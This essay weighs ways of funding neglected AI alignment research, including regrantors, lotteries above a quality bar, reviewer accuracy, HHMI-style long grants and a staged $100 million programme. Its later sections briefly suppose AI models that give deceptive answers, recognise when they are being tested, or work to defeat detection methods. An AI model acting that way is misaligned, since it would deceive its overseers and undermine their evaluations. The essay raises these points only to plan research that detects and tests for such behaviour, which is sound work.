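A *regrantor* is an expert who gives away someone else's money. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives each regrantor an independent budget. The regrantor finds a project and recommends a grant, and Manifund reviews the recommendation and sends the money. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, or an average of about $15,000 per grant.

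A regrantor can fund an unusual project within days because no colleague has to agree, and the limited budget restricts how much money bad judgement can waste. In one version of its 2026 programme, Manifund (2026) would start 10 to 15 people with $100,000 each and give more to those who make exciting grants. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because specialists know a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. This argument seems plausible for the first few grants, but it is a weaker reason to give the same person $5 million.

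Manifund's best evidence is a set of grants to Timaeus, a research group that needed money to get started. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient. By Manifund's calculation, the original stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme has cost.

This shows that the regrantors spotted something a larger funder would later want. It doesn't show that the research made AI safer, because the calculation values Timaeus by what Coefficient was willing to pay. Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out, and another donor might have paid for Timaeus if the regrantors had not. The four backers didn't all judge the project independently, since Manifund notes that two of them added money because a third had already endorsed it.

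The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a similar system to make quick decisions between its main rounds. About 40 people each control $400,000 to $500,000 for "Speculation Grants". The fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure isn't an acceptance rate, because only applications with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed evaluation in the main round.

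Organisations that the main 2025 round recommended for funding had already been promised or paid about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded what the round later recommended. The early decisions were mostly consistent with the later ones, though this comparison leaves out any organisation that the main round recommended nothing for.

### A lottery above a quality bar

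A funder that doesn't know which of the good proposals is best can also use a modified lottery. Reviewers first remove proposals that are unsound, too expensive or potentially harmful. The funder then draws winners at random from the rest until it has spent its budget.

A 2026 funding round by grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, shows where a lottery might help. The round had $1 million and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. If the organisers had drawn 33 winners by lot from the 91, each would have had a 36% chance, and nobody would have had to decide whether the 33rd project was better than the 34th.

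How much a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how well reviewers can rank the proposals that meet its standard. Suppose 90 proposals meet it, 4% of them would succeed, and the funder can afford 30. A lottery would yield 1.2 successes on average. If reviewers could pick a top third in which 6% would succeed, funding that third would yield 1.8. If their ranking is close to random, a lottery loses almost nothing and saves their time. A lottery also funds some projects that don't match the reviewers' shared tastes.

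*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a trial of grant lotteries by the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences. In 2023 the academy called the first year's results "promising" because the money had reached a more diverse group of people and institutions. This is encouraging for a funder worried about shared tastes, but doesn't show whether the research was better. A lottery is also a poor way to award $50 million when only two teams could use it well.

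### How well reviewers predict success

The case for a lottery is stronger if review scores predict results poorly. The best data come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, which gives applications a percentile score, where lower is better.

Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that those with better scores tended to lead to more productive research. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 of these grants with a percentile of 20 or better and found that, within this group, scores were a poor guide to productivity, measured by citations of the papers the grants supported. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of lotteries, calls the differences between typical grants with high and low scores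 in this range trivial. It also cites smaller studies, of more than 400 and of 1,492 grants, with similar results.

These results are compatible, because reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from mediocre ones without being able to tell which strong proposal will do best. That would justify using reviewers to set a quality bar but not to rank the proposals above it. None of the studies can show how the applications the NIH rejected would have turned out, so they can't show how many of those were excellent.

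Reviewers may also be biased against the projects that a funder of neglected approaches most wants. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

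Because reviewers were assigned at random, the novel proposals' low scores can't be explained by organisers sending the strangest proposals to the harshest reviewers. Some of those proposals may still have deserved their low marks, since scores don't measure results. The finding about expertise is awkward for alignment funders who ask interpretability researchers to review interpretability proposals and theorists to review theory. If specialists are harsher on their own subject, proposals that happen to get non-specialist reviewers will have an advantage. A funder could correct for this by giving every proposal the same mix of specialist and non-specialist reviewers.

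### Long grants to people

In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in Mario Capecchi's grant application and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway and shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the techniques that came out of it. A funder can't judge from one such case how often ignoring reviewers works out.

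In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the idea more systematically by studying scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit that funds people rather than specific projects. HHMI usually appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and renews most of them at least once. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project.

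The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues removed people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

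| Outcome for HHMI scientists | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier one | 35% more |

The HHMI scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if the programme encouraged people to take risks. The groups looked much the same for about three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

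HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second, so about 61% of scientists were still in the programme after both. A scientist's achievements over the previous term improved the odds of renewal at the second review but not measurably at the first. Scientists who lost their appointments kept some funding for two years while they looked for other support.

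HHMI didn't assign its appointments at random, so its judges may simply have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do remarkable work. The scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil, a blog about science and research policy, suggests the effect may be too large to be true and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the programme could grow. Still, selection alone would not obviously produce more flops, which makes the risk-taking explanation more convincing.

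### Few large grants or many small ones

Studies of grant size mostly favour spreading money out. The literature review *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) found that many studies report flat or diminishing returns as grants get larger. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) reports diminishing returns among researchers in Québec. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites evidence that smaller grants seem to raise productivity more than the larger grants given to research centres.

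These studies tend to measure papers and citations per dollar. A funder who needs one breakthrough might reasonably prefer the HHMI pattern, in which output per dollar was no better but the best papers were much more common. Many recipients of small grants already had a university salary, a laboratory and students. A new alignment organisation has to pay for everything, so a grant that would be productive in a university might not cover its first hire.

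There is less evidence about small, long grants, which might suit a theorist who needs a salary for ten years and little else. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) finds that fewer than 1.5% of research grants last more than six years and are worth less than $1 million.

### Where alignment differs

All of these studies depend on being able to recognise success later, usually by counting citations, which measure how much other researchers used a paper. In alignment, citations can end up measuring agreement with the consensus. A paper can be widely used because it belongs to a crowded approach, and its method may still fail on systems more capable than any tested so far, while a neglected paper might contain the idea that works.

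HHMI could wait five years for its first serious review of results, and its scientists needed about that long to outperform their peers. A funder that expects very powerful AI in four years can't wait that long. It also can't choose from hundreds of prize winners who have already run a laboratory, because the field lacks senior researchers.

The findings about reviewers probably carry over better, since they concern how people judge proposals, whatever the subject. If NIH panels struggle to rank good proposals in a field with decades of results, alignment reviewers are unlikely to do much better. It would be sensible to rely less on reviewers' predictions and spend more on early tests that could prove a project wrong.

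### A $100 million programme

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over three years on approaches that other funders neglect. One way to divide it is:

| Part of the programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First grants | $30M | 50 projects, $600,000 each, for one year |
| Second grants | $50M | 10 projects, $5 million each, for two years |
| Winding down | $6M | Three more months for the other 40 projects |
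| Outside tests | $4M | Replications, new benchmarks and reviewers' time |
| Reserve | $10M | Slow projects and ideas that appear later |

If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, a first grant pays for two people and a second grant for about eight. The funder could make first grants larger for experiments that need a lot of compute and smaller for theory.

It would be risky to choose all 50 projects in the same way. Using several methods makes it less likely that the same mistake affects every choice. The funder might let ten reviewers each pick two projects independently, for a total of 20. Its staff could choose 15 more to cover assumptions that the first 20 neglect, then draw the last 15 by lottery from the remaining sound proposals. These groups are too small to show which method works best. If 20% of projects earn a second grant, each group of 15 would contain about three of them, and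 one or two more in either group could easily be luck.

Before the funder pays a first grant, it should agree in writing with the researchers on what the project will test, which result would count against it, who will judge, and what a larger grant would make possible. For example, a team building a detector for deceptive answers might agree to test it on a family of models not used in its development. The project would qualify for a second grant if the detector caught at least 80% of planted deceptions while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest answers. The project would stop if the detector caught less than 50% of the deceptions. For results in between, the judges would decide whether the failures look fixable.

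A theory project needs different criteria, such as proving a particular result or finding a counterexample. A counterexample that rules out a popular idea should count as a success for the researchers, even if it leaves no project to expand. Otherwise teams will choose questions with safe answers.

The judges should meet in the ninth month so that successful teams don't lose staff while they wait. Teams that don't continue would have the rest of their year and another three months to finish writing up and find other work.

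### What the review has to achieve

The staged programme spends only half of its money on second grants, so it pays off only if the review is reasonably good. Suppose one project in ten is promising, a promising project has a 10% chance of a major success if it gets $5 million, and the others have no chance. The funder could skip the first stage and give $5 million to each of 20 projects chosen at random. The table compares that with the staged programme, in which ten of the 50 projects always continue. For simplicity, the comparison counts no major successes from the reserve or the first grants themselves.

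| Strategy | Chance of at least one major success |
|---|---|
| 20 large grants at random | 18% |
| Staged, and the review keeps 80% of promising projects | 33% |
| Staged, and the review keeps 40% of them | 18% |
| Staged, and the review is no better than chance | 10% |

Choosing projects at random would keep 20% of the promising ones. In this example, the judges have to keep 40% before staging is worthwhile. That is difficult in a field where success is hard to recognise, which is the reason to spend $4 million on tests that outsiders design and run. A funder with no credible test for a group of projects would do better to fund fewer of them adequately from the start.

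Stopping 40 projects out of 50 is also far harsher than HHMI's first review, so it could discourage the risk-taking that made HHMI's approach attractive. The funder can reduce this danger by judging teams on whether they ran an informative test rather than on whether they got the result they hoped for. People who tested an idea well and found that it didn't work should be welcome to apply with a new idea.

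Some work can't produce an informative result in a year. The funder could use $3 million of the reserve to give five slow projects a second year at the original amount, provided the researchers say what they expect to know by the end of it. The other $7 million would be for new ideas after the first round or for second-stage projects that need more than their budgets. Any reserve still unspent after two years should go to the strongest projects, since holding it back longer would only make the programme smaller.

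The funder also needs to plan for projects that outgrow the programme. Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for the next, and $20 million to over $200 million for organisations ready to grow. The $100 million programme covers amounts like those in Tailwind's first two stages. A successful project will soon need more than the programme can provide, so the funder should ask larger funders at the start what evidence would persuade them to take over.

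### Signs that the programme is going wrong

Fifty projects can look diverse and still depend on one assumption. To check, the funder can ask every applicant which single finding would make the project pointless, then group the answers. If 15 teams answer "models can tell when we are testing them", $9 million of first grants depends on that being false. The review may add to this concentration, because tests on current models favour approaches that assume future models will be similar. Later, if several teams run into the same obstacle at once, that is a warning sign of a shared assumption. The funder could spend $1 million testing the assumption before it commits $5 million to each team that relies on it.

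Projects that never end are easier to spot. If a funder has reviewed 20 grants and renewed them all, either it chose extraordinarily well or its reviews have no effect. Even at HHMI's lenient renewal rate for first reviews, the chance of renewing all 20 would be about 3%. Other signs are criteria that change after the results arrive and extensions that nobody planned. The person who championed a project should be able to argue for it at the review but not make the decision. A decent winding-down grant also helps, since it is hard to vote against renewal when doing so would put people out of work the following week.

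A grant can be too small without anyone noticing, because the team still produces something. But the team might spend much of its time applying for more money, hire nobody, or repeatedly report inconclusive results. A negative result is a reason to stop, but an inconclusive one may only mean that the team couldn't afford enough experiments. Very small grants are still useful for very small questions. One regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, who later founded an organisation that has raised over $2 million. That was a sensible amount to spend on finding out whether he should pursue the work, but it couldn't have funded the research programme that followed.

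The hardest failure to detect is progress on a measure that has stopped tracking the real aim. Suppose a team's deception detector improves from 70% to 95% on the team's own test, but only from 60% to 62% on an outside test. Most of the improvement is specific to the team's test, but a funder who saw only the 95% would probably give the team a second grant. Outside tests help, provided the team can't see them in advance and someone replaces them once they become familiar. But every test uses models that exist today, so even a good score doesn't show whether the method would work on a more capable system that was trying to defeat it. Reviewers should ask each team to explain in plain language why its method would work on such a system, and should worry if the explanation gets shorter every year while the scores go up.
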